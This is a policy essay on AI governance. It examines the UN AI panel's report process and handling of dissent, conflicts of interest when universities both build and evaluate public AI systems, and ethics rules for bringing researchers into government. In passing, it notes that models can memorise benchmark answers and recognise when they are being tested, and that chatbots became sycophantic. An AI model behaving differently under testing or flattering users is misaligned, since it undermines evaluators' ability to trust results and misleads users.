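A ministry that commissions its own assessment could draw on each of these models. It could set the questions, since it knows what it has to decide, and publish them at the outset. The experts could then add questions, with a sentence on why each one matters. This would let them raise any awkward subject the ministry had avoided, and let readers see whether the additions drifted towards the experts' own research interests.

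### Drafting and review

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members in February 2026, and they wrote the report in only about a month and a half, Maria Ressa told reporters at a United Nations press briefing on 1 July. Any member could read any working group's drafts and attend its meetings. After a retreat in Madrid in April, the members added an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text.

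The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, partly because so many people review the drafts. That pace is too slow for a useful assessment of AI. The UN panel reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Ressa said that the report's figures ran through May and already felt old on 1 July.

Still, a few weeks of outside review would have helped. In a box on cybersecurity, the panel wrote that AI models had driven a "1,000% surge" in the discovery of security flaws in the Firefox browser. The same sentence gives figures of 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, a rise of at least 1,300%. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but an outside reader checking the arithmetic would have found it. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the panel might set up a way to consult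 experts and stakeholders beyond its own members. The panel could start by having each number checked by someone who didn't help write the passage. Such checks matter even more for the short thematic briefs that the panel can publish between annual reports, because Oweke expects them to get less scientific scrutiny.

The two AI reports also draw on each other. Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of impacts and risks. The panel also cites the Safety Report when it writes that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Bengio leads both bodies. This overlap is an efficient use of scarce experts, but a government that finds the same conclusion in both reports does not have two independent confirmations of it.

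### Who approves the text

When the IPCC finishes a report, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must reach consensus on the wording. They do not negotiate the long chapters behind it this way. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few academics. But any delegation can hold out for weaker wording, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

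No government approves the UN panel's text in this way, as far as the public rules show. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the secretariat's role as support and the findings as "not subject to UN review or approval". That probably rules out review or approval by member states too, although the answer does not mention them. The panel can work faster and more freely as a result, but a government that dislikes a finding never agreed to it and can ignore it with little consequence.

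Before the panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise in which a committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft the annual report by consensus and include "all credible positions". A council of 40 member states would then review it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would require a two-thirds majority, or 27 states if all of them voted. The footnotes are a good idea because they leave the experts' text intact and show who objects. The power to amend is harder to defend because 27 governments could rewrite a scientific finding without showing it was wrong.

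### Disagreement inside the UN panel

In June, the European Union asked the co-chairs how the panel would settle real scientific disagreements and show them in its report. Ressa answered that any member could challenge language, add evidence or record that they could not support a particular wording, and that this dissent "stays visible".

Dissent may have stayed visible to the other members, but readers of the report see little of it. The executive summary and the main chapter on the evidence attribute no dissent to any member. According to a disclaimer at the front, the text reflects a broad consensus and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Readers cannot tell which sentences some members disagree with, how many disagree or why.

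Ressa told reporters something different, that the report is "the minimum we all agree on", which is hard to square with the disclaimer. She also called it the floor of the panel's concern, not the ceiling, because 40 scientists who must agree build towards the centre. This would be true if negotiation removed only the most alarming claims. But it can just as easily remove a sceptic's doubt about an alarming claim that stayed in, and the report could then overstate the panel's concern.

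A week after publication, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made this one of their main criticisms. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. Forty experts from many disciplines are bound to disagree, and the researchers argued that a scientific panel is valuable because it makes contested questions visible. Virginia Dignum was not opposed to the idea of the panel, having served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

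The criticism is fair for some chapters but not others. On jobs, the panel cited both a study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data that showed almost no effect. It also reported economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output.

The panel was much less open to different views about the future of AI itself. Its main takeaway is that the field is advancing towards networks of agents and "ultimately, self-improving systems", and its list of possible trajectories does not include a plateau. Yet Bengio told reporters on the day of publication that some researchers think AI has already reached one. He saw no evidence for that view, but added that companies could stop making progress as soon as the next month and that nobody knows what AI will be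 able to do in two years. He also explained why this matters to governments. If progress stops, poorer countries can catch up, but if it continues exponentially, the gap will probably grow. That explanation would have been more useful in the report than the single path it describes.

### Priorities and other people's evidence

Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel had not explained its priorities. They thought it emphasized the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and covered the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems much less thoroughly. This emphasis resembles the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues did not doubt those members' integrity, but they complained that readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because the panel judged it important or because of who sits on the panel.

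The report is broader than this suggests, with long passages on neglected languages and sexualised deepfakes of children. The researchers also thought the panel had focused on the inadequacies of governance and neglected existing laws, though the panel wrote that most of the instruments needed already exist. But the researchers are right about the method. Bengio said the members had picked the most pressing themes relevant to policy, but that does not explain how they ranked one danger above another.

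Their most serious criticism is that the panel relied on developers' figures, and on evidence from sources close to developers, without explaining how it had corrected for a problem it had itself identified. The panel had warned that the companies being evaluated largely design the methods for testing safety, and that government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share.

The criticism is strongest where the panel gave a figure without identifying its source in the text. For example, it wrote that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code" without naming a company or explaining how the share was measured. Readers have to follow a reference number to learn whether the figure describes the whole industry or one firm. The difference matters because the figure supports a warning about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

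It is weaker for another of the researchers' examples, the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. The panel's chart of that trend uses data from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR needs developers' cooperation for some of its work, but it designs the measure itself, and a company cannot simply announce the result. An assessment ought to distinguish METR's estimate from a company's announcement rather than put both under one heading.

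The same chapter reports scores on benchmarks, which are standardised tests of AI. On the page after the first set of scores, the panel warns that models can memorise published answers, score so high that a test no longer separates them, and recognise when someone is testing them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, was therefore not quite right to complain that the chapter leans on benchmarks without acknowledging their limits. But the panel did not apply these warnings to particular scores, so the general warning on page 15 is little help to an official who copies a percentage from page 36.

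Three of the remedies that Tucker and colleagues proposed concern how the report is written. The panel should publish how it weighs evidence, ranks priorities and makes decisions when members disagree. It should release meeting summaries and its responses to expert feedback. Where there is no consensus, it should present the competing views in calibrated language, in which each term expresses a fixed degree of certainty. The IPCC already does this, and uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%.

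The first and third would take little effort and should come first. Meeting summaries are more doubtful, because a member may hesitate to contradict their own government if the record names them. Summaries that give the arguments without the names would mostly avoid this problem. The panel's first annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, and Bengio has said the panel intends to refine its processes before then.

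### Facts without recommendations

The panel made no policy recommendations. This was only partly a choice, because its mandate asks for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The governments at the Global Dialogue are supposed to prescribe policy. Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, says the panel made the choice to keep its work from becoming politicised.

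At the United Nations briefing in July, Bengio defended the separation of science and policy. He argued that facts are distinct from people's preferences and get distorted when the two are mixed. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions can be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

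These are good reasons, but the countries with the fewest experts lose the most. Unlike a large ministry, a small one may have nobody who can turn a finding into a draft law. The Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, asked in June whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". A journalist from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, and was told that making recommendations was not the panel's role.

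The panel could have compared ways to examine models before release, such as tests by the developer, a national institute or an international body, without recommending any of them. It could have set out what access each would need and which faults each would probably miss, and left the choice to governments.

Panels that avoid making recommendations also tend to make them implicitly. The panel wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that banning generative AI for all minors would conflict with its benefits in education and healthcare. Both claims may be correct, but they are policy positions. Because the panel was officially not taking positions, it did not compare them with the alternatives, as an open recommendation would require.

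Salvaggio also argues that, in trying to be neutral, the panel described AI as if nobody had made it. It wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users, when companies had trained the models in ways that strengthened the habit and then released them. He contrasts this with the IPCC, which reports year after year that human activity causes global warming. The panel was not consistent about this, since it wrote elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. But he is right that naming a cause is a finding, and a panel can do it without telling governments how to respond.

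### How to report a company's figure

The UN panel's box on cybersecurity cites results from CyberGym, an academic benchmark of 1,507 tasks. Each task requires an AI agent to reproduce a known vulnerability in real software. The panel wrote that preview versions of 2026 models had succeeded on 83.1% of the tasks, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier. In that passage, the panel did not name the models, give a source or say who ran the test.

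The writers should first find out where the number came from. Academics designed CyberGym, which is reassuring, but a company may still have run it on its own model and picked favourable settings. If a company also wrote the test it ran, it could have chosen tasks that suit its model, and the writers should label the result as coming from the company's own test. The panel did this well in a footnote on the number of chatbot users, where it named OpenAI as the source and noted that no provider publishes comparable figures across platforms.

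The next step is to decide how much weight the score deserves. Memorisation could matter far more than chance, which with 1,507 tasks would move a score of 83.1% by only about two percentage points either way. The vulnerabilities are already known, so the model may have seen descriptions of them, or the repairs, during training. The score also does not show that the model can find new flaws or break into a defended network. And a company gains from a high score because it advertises the model, even if it also invites restrictions.

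Other evidence can raise or lower the weight a claim deserves. The Firefox figures come from Mozilla, which makes the browser and had to repair each flaw. They are better evidence that AI helps find unknown weaknesses, although a count of repairs does not measure how dangerous the flaws were.

Now suppose that the writers learn that the developer ran CyberGym itself, that nobody outside has repeated the test, and that six of the panel's 40 members distrust the result. These details are invented, but an honest entry based on them could read:

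> CyberGym is an academic test of 1,507 tasks, each requiring an AI agent to reproduce a known software vulnerability. The developer reports that its unreleased model succeeded on 83.1% of the tasks, compared with 66.6% for its previous model. The developer ran both tests, and no outside group has repeated them. Thirty-four members conclude, with medium confidence, that the new model is considerably better at exploiting known flaws. Six members consider the size of the gain unproven, because the model may have seen these flaws during training. A test on flaws discovered after training would help settle the question.

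Panel members who dissent should write their own statement of the objection, since the majority may soften it without meaning to. The panel also needs a threshold for including dissents, or any member could add unsupported objections throughout the report. It could require dissenters to cite evidence or identify a specific weakness in the majority's evidence, and to keep to a fixed length. A dissent that meets these requirements should be included even if only one member holds it.

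The label and the minority view also have to go into the executive summary whenever the claim does, because many ministers will read nothing else. Summaries can easily lose details. In its chapter on the economy, the UN panel wrote that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changed this to "over 60% of jobs", changed 1940 to 1945, and did not mention that the figure was for the United States.

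## Universities that build or run public AI systems

Some universities both build AI for governments and assess it. When such a university tests its own model, its figures deserve the same scrutiny as a company's, because its reputation, grants and future contracts are at stake even if it has no shareholders.

### Apertus in Switzerland

The best-known current example is Apertus, a family of large language models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The team released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). The team also released the training code, the tests and the means to reconstruct the training data (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*), whereas developers of "open" models often release only the parameters.

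Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and audio, followed on 24 July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), the canton of Ticino runs its own translation service on Apertus, a model built by universities, so that it doesn't have to send sensitive documents to a commercial provider. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the team is training the next version for release in early 2027. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, told a conference in Zurich that Switzerland cannot count on access to foreign models.

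Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model many times without ever using it.

Much of the public support comes as computing time. CSCS gave more than 10 million GPU hours (one hour on one AI chip) on its Alps supercomputer to Apertus and related research, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* reports a further 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, shared among the projects of the wider Swiss AI Initiative. Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, also contributes and offers Apertus to its business customers.

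Alps is a public research supercomputer that many other scientists use, including climate and weather researchers. Its director, Thomas Schulthess, estimated that running it would cost 15 to 20 million francs, according to Euronews (2024). *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final training run for the larger Apertus model took over 6 million GPU hours in about three months. That is roughly a quarter of what the machine's 10,752 main AI chips could deliver in that time.

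Preparing the training text for Apertus temporarily made shared storage less available to other CSCS users. Large-scale visits to websites from CSCS also looked like a cyberattack to outside internet providers, who could have blocked addresses that other research depended on. CSCS has since changed its procedures. It could also move extra machines to Apertus to meet release deadlines. This helped the project but put CSCS in an awkward position, because it was both a developer of the model and the host of everyone else's work.

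As a safeguard, CSCS has independent experts review ordinary applications for free computing time, according to Communications of the ACM. But the Swiss AI Initiative also allocates hours on Alps through its own calls, the latest of which closed on 14 September 2026. A researcher who wanted those hours to look for serious faults in Apertus would have to ask the initiative that develops it.

### The Genesis Mission

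The United States is spending far more. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, by executive order in November 2025. More than 15 federal agencies now contribute money, data and facilities, and their commitments exceed $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

The Department of Energy started the programme and announced its first 278 projects in July 2026. The department reported that universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. MeriTalk puts the available research funding at $293 million, the amount given in the department's March call for applications. Skinner writes that the 278 awards share up to $5 billion, but that figure probably refers to the government-wide commitments.

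Universities also manage several of the department's 17 national laboratories under contract. The University of California manages Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, and Stanford University manages SLAC. A university can therefore lead one Genesis project on its own campus while managing a laboratory that builds, hosts or checks another.

Companies also have a large part in the programme. Partners have promised over $800 million in support, including computing credits and access to their models, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission* states that every team applying for the larger phase two awards must include an industry partner and either a national laboratory or one of the department's scientific facilities. The awards range from $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to MeriTalk. The rule gives academics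 access to equipment and practical experience they might otherwise lack. However, every large project also creates new ties between a laboratory and a company, and leaves fewer people who could check the results without having a stake in them.

Independent checks are especially important for the security projects. According to GovCon Wire, one aims to speed up weapons design, and another to detect biological threats and trace their source. Few outsiders will have the clearance to examine either project.

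If the department's ordinary research funding shrinks, researchers may be more cautious about telling it that its favoured AI project doesn't work, because their laboratories would have more to lose. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, called universities "a pillar" of its success at a congressional hearing. At the same hearing, Representative Deborah Ross objected to the administration's proposed 7% cut to the department's Office of Science, AIP reported.

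### Three kinds of organisational conflict

US procurement law has dealt with organisational conflicts of interest for decades. The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), and lawyers usually sort the conflicts into unequal access to information, biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. These categories are useful anywhere, including places where the rules don't apply, such as a Swiss canton.

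Suppose a labour ministry hires a university to design a model that answers questions about unemployment benefits. The university then runs the service, evaluates it for the ministry and hopes to win the contract for its replacement.

A contractor has unequal access to information when it holds non-public information that could give it an unfair advantage in a competition, according to George Washington University. The university that runs the benefits service can see which questions the model gets wrong, when demand peaks and perhaps what the ministry is willing to pay, while rival bidders have to guess. Feedback from everyday use is valuable enough that the Apertus team has arranged to get it through Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton. Since September, Lumo users who choose Apertus have been able to agree to share their anonymised chats with the researchers, Blick reports.

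Biased ground rules occur when a contractor helps write the terms of a competition it may enter. The university might advise the ministry to require that the next model have fully open training data and handle Romansh well, because the university values both and its own model offers them. Even if sincere, this advice could exclude a cheaper model that answers questions about benefits better.

A milder version of this problem can arise in general advice to governments. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, set out how a government should choose between buying a language model and building one. They disclose that some of them led the work on Apertus or on SEA-LION, a publicly funded family of models from Singapore. They describe their framework as neutral, and parts of it do run against their interests as builders. For instance, they warn that training a model from scratch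 is extremely costly and that adapting an existing open model is often more practical.

But they warn that countries which delay will build up "capability debt", and suggest the market value of AI companies as one reference point for a budget. They acknowledge that these valuations reflect far more than a model. A ministry that based its budget on them could greatly overestimate what a university needs, which would benefit universities that build models. The ministry should get a second estimate from someone who will not receive the money.

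A contractor has impaired objectivity when it must give unbiased advice but another of its interests gives it a reason not to. A university that evaluates its own benefits model has this conflict, and declarations of interests by individual staff would not remove it.

The developers of Apertus had a lot of discretion in testing it. They call it "the leading fully open LLM today" in the same report that contains their evaluations. They used established benchmarks, but they also devised a test of harms and decided which risks their spot checks would leave out. Developers have to test their own models, and these were unusually open about it, publishing their test suites and warning users not to deploy Apertus without additional testing. But publishing the tests does not fund anyone to repeat them. General benchmarks also do not measure how often the model mistranslates a tax ruling, so the canton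 of Ticino has to check that on its own documents.

### What the US rules require

A US contracting officer must identify potential organisational conflicts of interest as early as possible and avoid, neutralise or mitigate the significant ones before awarding a contract, according to Jackson Kelly's *The Appearance of Partiality or Impropriety*. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.505 General rules* (2026) leave much to the officer's common sense and judgement, because conflicts can arise in situations that the rules do not list.

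Some limits are stricter. Under the 2002 text in the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor generally may not supply a system that the government buys using a work statement the contractor helped to prepare. It also may not evaluate its own offers without safeguards for objectivity. But the bar on supplying does not apply to contractors that developed and designed the system. The reasoning is that a developer's head start is unavoidable and the government benefits from its knowledge. Universities that build AI would often fall under this exception, which weakens the protection against requirements written to favor a contractor's own system where that protection would be most useful.

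These rules also cover procurement contracts and generally leave out research grants. Many university projects in Genesis may therefore fall outside them.

Most national laboratories have additional duties because they are federally funded research and development centres, which contractors run to meet a long-term government need. Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation gives these centres unusual access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, they must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, be free from organisational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose their affairs to their sponsoring agency. They may not use their privileged access to compete with private companies. Each agreement can last at most five years, and the sponsor must review the need for the centre before renewing it.

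These duties work best when a laboratory is judging a company for the government, because a laboratory that owns no stake in the company and cannot bid against it has little reason to favour or harm it. The duties offer much less protection when the laboratory is judging its sponsor's own programme. In Genesis, the Department of Energy funds the laboratories, receives their disclosures and wants the programme to succeed. A laboratory could disclose everything to the department, as the rule requires, without the public learning of a failed project.

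### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is an older example of how separate evaluation can work over several years. Since 2016, the county has used a statistical model from university researchers to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The model, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, draws on government records, including those on births, public health insurance, mental health, jail and probation. According to the Pulitzer Center, it scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will enter foster care within two years. A social worker sees the score and decides whether to investigate.

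Allegheny County developed the tool with a team that included Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The county then paid other people to assess the tool. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill wrote an ethical analysis. According to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, their analysis found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. After an open request for proposals, the county awarded two evaluation contracts. Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, studied how staff used the tool, and Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University studied its effects.

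The builders therefore did not have the final say on their own work. The project also has a fuller public record than most government AI projects. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published the builders' methods, the ethical analysis, the county's reply and the evaluations together in *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019).

But the county was already committed to the tool when it commissioned all these studies. It also went back to the same Stanford researchers for a second evaluation. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) examined whether the tool increased the share of higher-risk children whose cases staff investigated, and whether it reduced later reports and removals. Rehiring the researchers meant the county didn't have to teach a new team how the system worked. It may also have given them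 a reason to value their relationship with the county, though nothing suggests that this influenced their findings.

Outsiders focused on other questions. The Associated Press investigated the tool and found potential bias and a lack of transparency. In a 2023 audit, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that the developers had made policy choices through seemingly technical decisions, including which records counted against a family and how the tool turned predictions into scores.

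By January 2023 the US Justice Department was also examining concerns that the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reported the county's reply that it was "not aware of any concerns about the inclusion of these variables" from earlier evaluations or community feedback. If that is right, several years of commissioned work had not warned the county about a problem that worried federal civil rights lawyers, even though the county had hired separate evaluators.

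A federal judge has refused to dismiss a disabled couple's lawsuit against the county over the removal of their child, according to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that criticises child welfare agencies. The couple's lawyers say a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The court has not decided whether the allegations are true, and because the defendants are people, the case may end without a ruling on the tool itself.

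### Remedies when few institutions are capable

A government can respond to organisational conflicts of interest in several ways, but some become much harder when only a few institutions know how to do the work.

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it can miss | Cost in a small field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts for building and evaluating | The builder chooses its own evaluator | One ministry may still set the questions for both | Moderate, because the evaluators must learn the system |
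| A second institution as checker | Evaluators protect their own employer | The two institutions may share grants or projects | High if the checker must come from abroad or train new staff |
| A bar on bidding for follow-on work | An adviser writes rules that suit its next bid | A biased evaluation of the current system | High, because the government may lose its best adviser or its best bidder |
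| A test protocol published in advance | Someone drops a test after seeing a bad result | The protocol itself leaves out an important harm | Low, though some test questions must stay secret |

People who can build models are scarce, and Lu and colleagues describe those with experience of large-scale training as extremely scarce. The Apertus report has authors from seven Swiss universities and colleges, as well as CSCS and institutions outside the university system. Switzerland therefore has few institutions with the relevant knowledge and no connection to the project, although one contributor at the University of Bern doesn't give all of Bern's researchers a conflict of interest.

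Testing a government service usually takes different skills from training a model. Translators can find errors in Ticino's documents, and experts in benefits law can recognise bad advice, without knowing how to train a model. A ministry needs specialists in model training only for some questions, such as whether the developers removed personal data properly. It could hire them from abroad for that part and keep the rest of the evaluation at home.

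Separate contracts, an outside checker and a published protocol should therefore be standard for any model that affects people's rights. The checker should be free to add questions. With that freedom, the Allegheny evaluators might have looked at disability earlier. The contract should also let the checker publish without the ministry's consent.

A total bar on follow-on bids is harder to justify. If only two universities can maintain a public model, excluding one leaves the other with no competition. Instead, the builder could explain publicly what it has learned, and someone who will not bid could write the specification. To reduce unequal access to information, the ministry could remove personal data from the error logs and user statistics and give them to all bidders. Sheppard Mullin lists this kind of release as a remedy, along with firewalls that keep one team's information from another.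 A firewall is unlikely to work in a small research group, where the same few people write the bid and run the service. According to JD Supra, remedies lighter than a total bar can increase the number of contractors available to an agency.

### Plans for larger public projects

Several proposals would create a much larger public AI project, usually modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states fund together. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants €35 billion over three years for a "CERN for AI" that would develop trustworthy systems. The project would accept private money after "rigorous screening" and balance quick decisions with oversight. The think tank's later design, *Building CERN for AI*, borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency known for giving programme managers wide freedom, and would give scientists autonomy in their research.

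Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, and Morten Irgens also want a single European centre as independent as CERN, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). Independence would protect researchers from ministers who want favourable findings and companies that want contracts, but it does not settle who would check the researchers' work.

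A group of intergovernmental research organisations has proposed an AI Research Council that would define Europe's strategy for AI in science and oversee how others carry it out (EMBL, *A European strategy for AI in science*, 2025). Centres of excellence would do much of the research, and large European research organisations could host some of them. The council would give more formal control to scientists who understand the work. But its members could also set the research priorities and then judge centres at their own organisations, which would combine biased ground rules with impaired objectivity. At a minimum, members should not vote on or evaluate a centre at their own organisation.

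In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests going further than Europe by pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project. He argues that this could help make AI secure, safe and globally beneficial, though he is not certain it is the right plan.

Others doubt that the world needs another AI developer. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the main obstacles to AI safety are weak enforcement and a lack of political will, and proposes a treaty with red lines and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspectorate that did not build AI would have no model of its own to protect, and it could also inspect a CERN for AI if governments created one.

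The inspectors would need a separate budget and should not depend on the project for grants or computing time. That would be difficult in Europe, since a €35 billion project would probably employ or fund many of the people qualified to inspect it. Governments would have to set aside money for inspectors before the project started hiring.

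## Bringing researchers into government

A government that wants its own inspectors, or just officials who can understand an evaluator's report, has to recruit from the universities and companies where AI researchers work. It can hire researchers permanently or for a few years, borrow them from a university, take their advice part-time, or accept fellows whose salaries a foundation pays.

| Route | Who pays | Who directs the work | Ethics rules | What the person returns to |
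|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hire | The government | The agency | The full rules for civil servants | Nothing fixed, since they may never leave |
| Fixed-term hire | The government | The agency | The same, for as long as the job lasts | The job market, or a university post if they took leave |
| Secondment | The university, the agency or both | The agency | The agency's rules, plus the university's own | Their old job |
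| Part-time adviser | The agency by the day, or nobody | The agency, for particular tasks | Lighter rules in some respects | A main job they never left |
| Foundation-paid fellow | A foundation, usually through a non-profit or university | The office that hosts them | Depends on the legal form of the placement | Often the job market |

### How the routes work in practice

Permanent staff have the fewest outside ties and remember why earlier tests went wrong. But few AI researchers want to give up publishing and private-sector pay permanently, so governments increasingly offer shorter appointments. At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the US testing centre should recruit people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

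NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, used direct-hire authority in its notice for one of the centre's jobs, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. This authority lets NIST skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates because there is a severe shortage of them. NIST can extend the appointment up to four years without another competition. New staff must file a confidential report on their finances within 30 days and again every year. Candidates qualify through practical experience, paid or unpaid, and a doctorate doesn't count towards the qualifications.

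The US government also runs a larger fixed-term programme, the US Tech Force, which offers two-year posts to early-career technologists (FedScoop, *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*). By November 2026 it had hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers to secure government systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

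Secondment suits academics who want to return to academia, and governments can also second staff to each other. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that the two countries' AI institutes will exchange staff under an agreement between them. Such exchanges create no new ties to companies, but they don't increase the total number of public-sector testers.

Some arrangements fall between these categories. NIST says its research associates work beside its scientists but are paid through a partner university. They are not federal employees and don't work only on the agency's mission (NIST 2026). NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* shows that the testing centre was also offering guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits in December 2025. Rules for federal employees don't automatically cover such people, so the agency has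 to put equivalent duties into its agreements with them.

### Borrowed and part-time staff in the United States

US agencies usually borrow professors under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. It covers staff of universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits, but not companies. A candidate must have held a career position at the home institution for at least 90 days. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. Anyone who has served four years in a row must return to the home institution for at least 12 months before another assignment.

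An agency can give a professor a temporary federal appointment or take them on detail. A professor on detail remains an employee of the university, and the agency reimburses all, some or none of their pay. The agency directs the work in both cases. A professor on detail also counts as a federal employee under the main criminal laws on conflicts of interest, even if the university pays their salary.

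Someone who wants to keep another job can become a special government employee. Section 202 of title 18 of the US Code defines a special government employee as a person whom an agency engages, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The agency estimates the number of days in good faith beforehand, so an adviser who unexpectedly works more than 130 days doesn't automatically lose the status.

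Section 209 forbids federal employees to take a private salary for their government work, but it exempts special government employees. They may also represent outside clients before the government more freely than regular staff, though not on specific cases they have handled as officials.

### Financial conflicts, waivers and leaving

The 130-day status does not relax section 208, which makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice or making a recommendation counts as taking part. The law also treats certain other interests as the employee's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an outside employer and any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the violation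 was wilful.

A professor on detail to the government still has the university as an outside employer. If the university built the model being tested and could gain or lose money from the result, the professor has to stay out of the test, even if they own no shares.

Regulators exempt interests they consider too small or remote to matter. Diversified mutual funds are exempt, and an employee may work on a matter involving specific companies while holding up to $15,000 of their publicly traded shares. A tester with $10,000 of Alphabet shares could therefore probably help to test a Google model. The exemption doesn't cover shares in private companies, however small the stake, which matters because AI start-ups often pay staff partly in equity. Academics on leave from a university may also work on general policies that affect it, provided the policies affect it only as one of a class.

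An agency can waive the ban in advance and in writing. It must usually find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the person's service. For special government employees on federal advisory committees, the agency may instead certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. This second test is lenient in AI because the case for a waiver is stronger when fewer people understand a subject, however large the interest. Members of the public who know about either kind of waiver can request a copy.

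A separate ethics regulation, which is not criminal law, covers past jobs. For a year after leaving a company, an official should generally avoid specific matters in which that company is a party, if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can authorise them to take part anyway. An engineer who moves from OpenAI to the testing centre would normally stay out of tests of OpenAI's models for a year, unless the centre decided it needed them.

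People who leave government may work for whomever they like in most cases, but section 207 limits what they can do in the new job:

- They may never contact the government on an employer's behalf, with intent to influence it, about a specific matter they handled personally and substantially as officials.
- For two years the same applies to specific matters that were under their responsibility during their last year in office, even if they did no work on them.
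- Senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any matter for a year. This ban exempts special government employees who worked fewer than 60 days in their final year, and former officials who speak for a university that employs them.

Officials with certain roles in contracts worth more than $10 million also have to wait a year before they can take pay from the contractor. These rules don't stop a former tester from joining a developer the day after leaving government and explaining to colleagues, in general terms, how government tests work. Confidentiality rules still protect particular secrets, but former testers take the judgement they developed in government to their new jobs.

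### Seconded academics at a British research council

The UK relies less on criminal law. Under guidance updated in May 2026, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, requires all secondees to declare their interests every year and bars them from using its confidential information in their other job. EPSRC's safeguards for executive secondees, who help to run the organisation, depend on how closely their work involves money.

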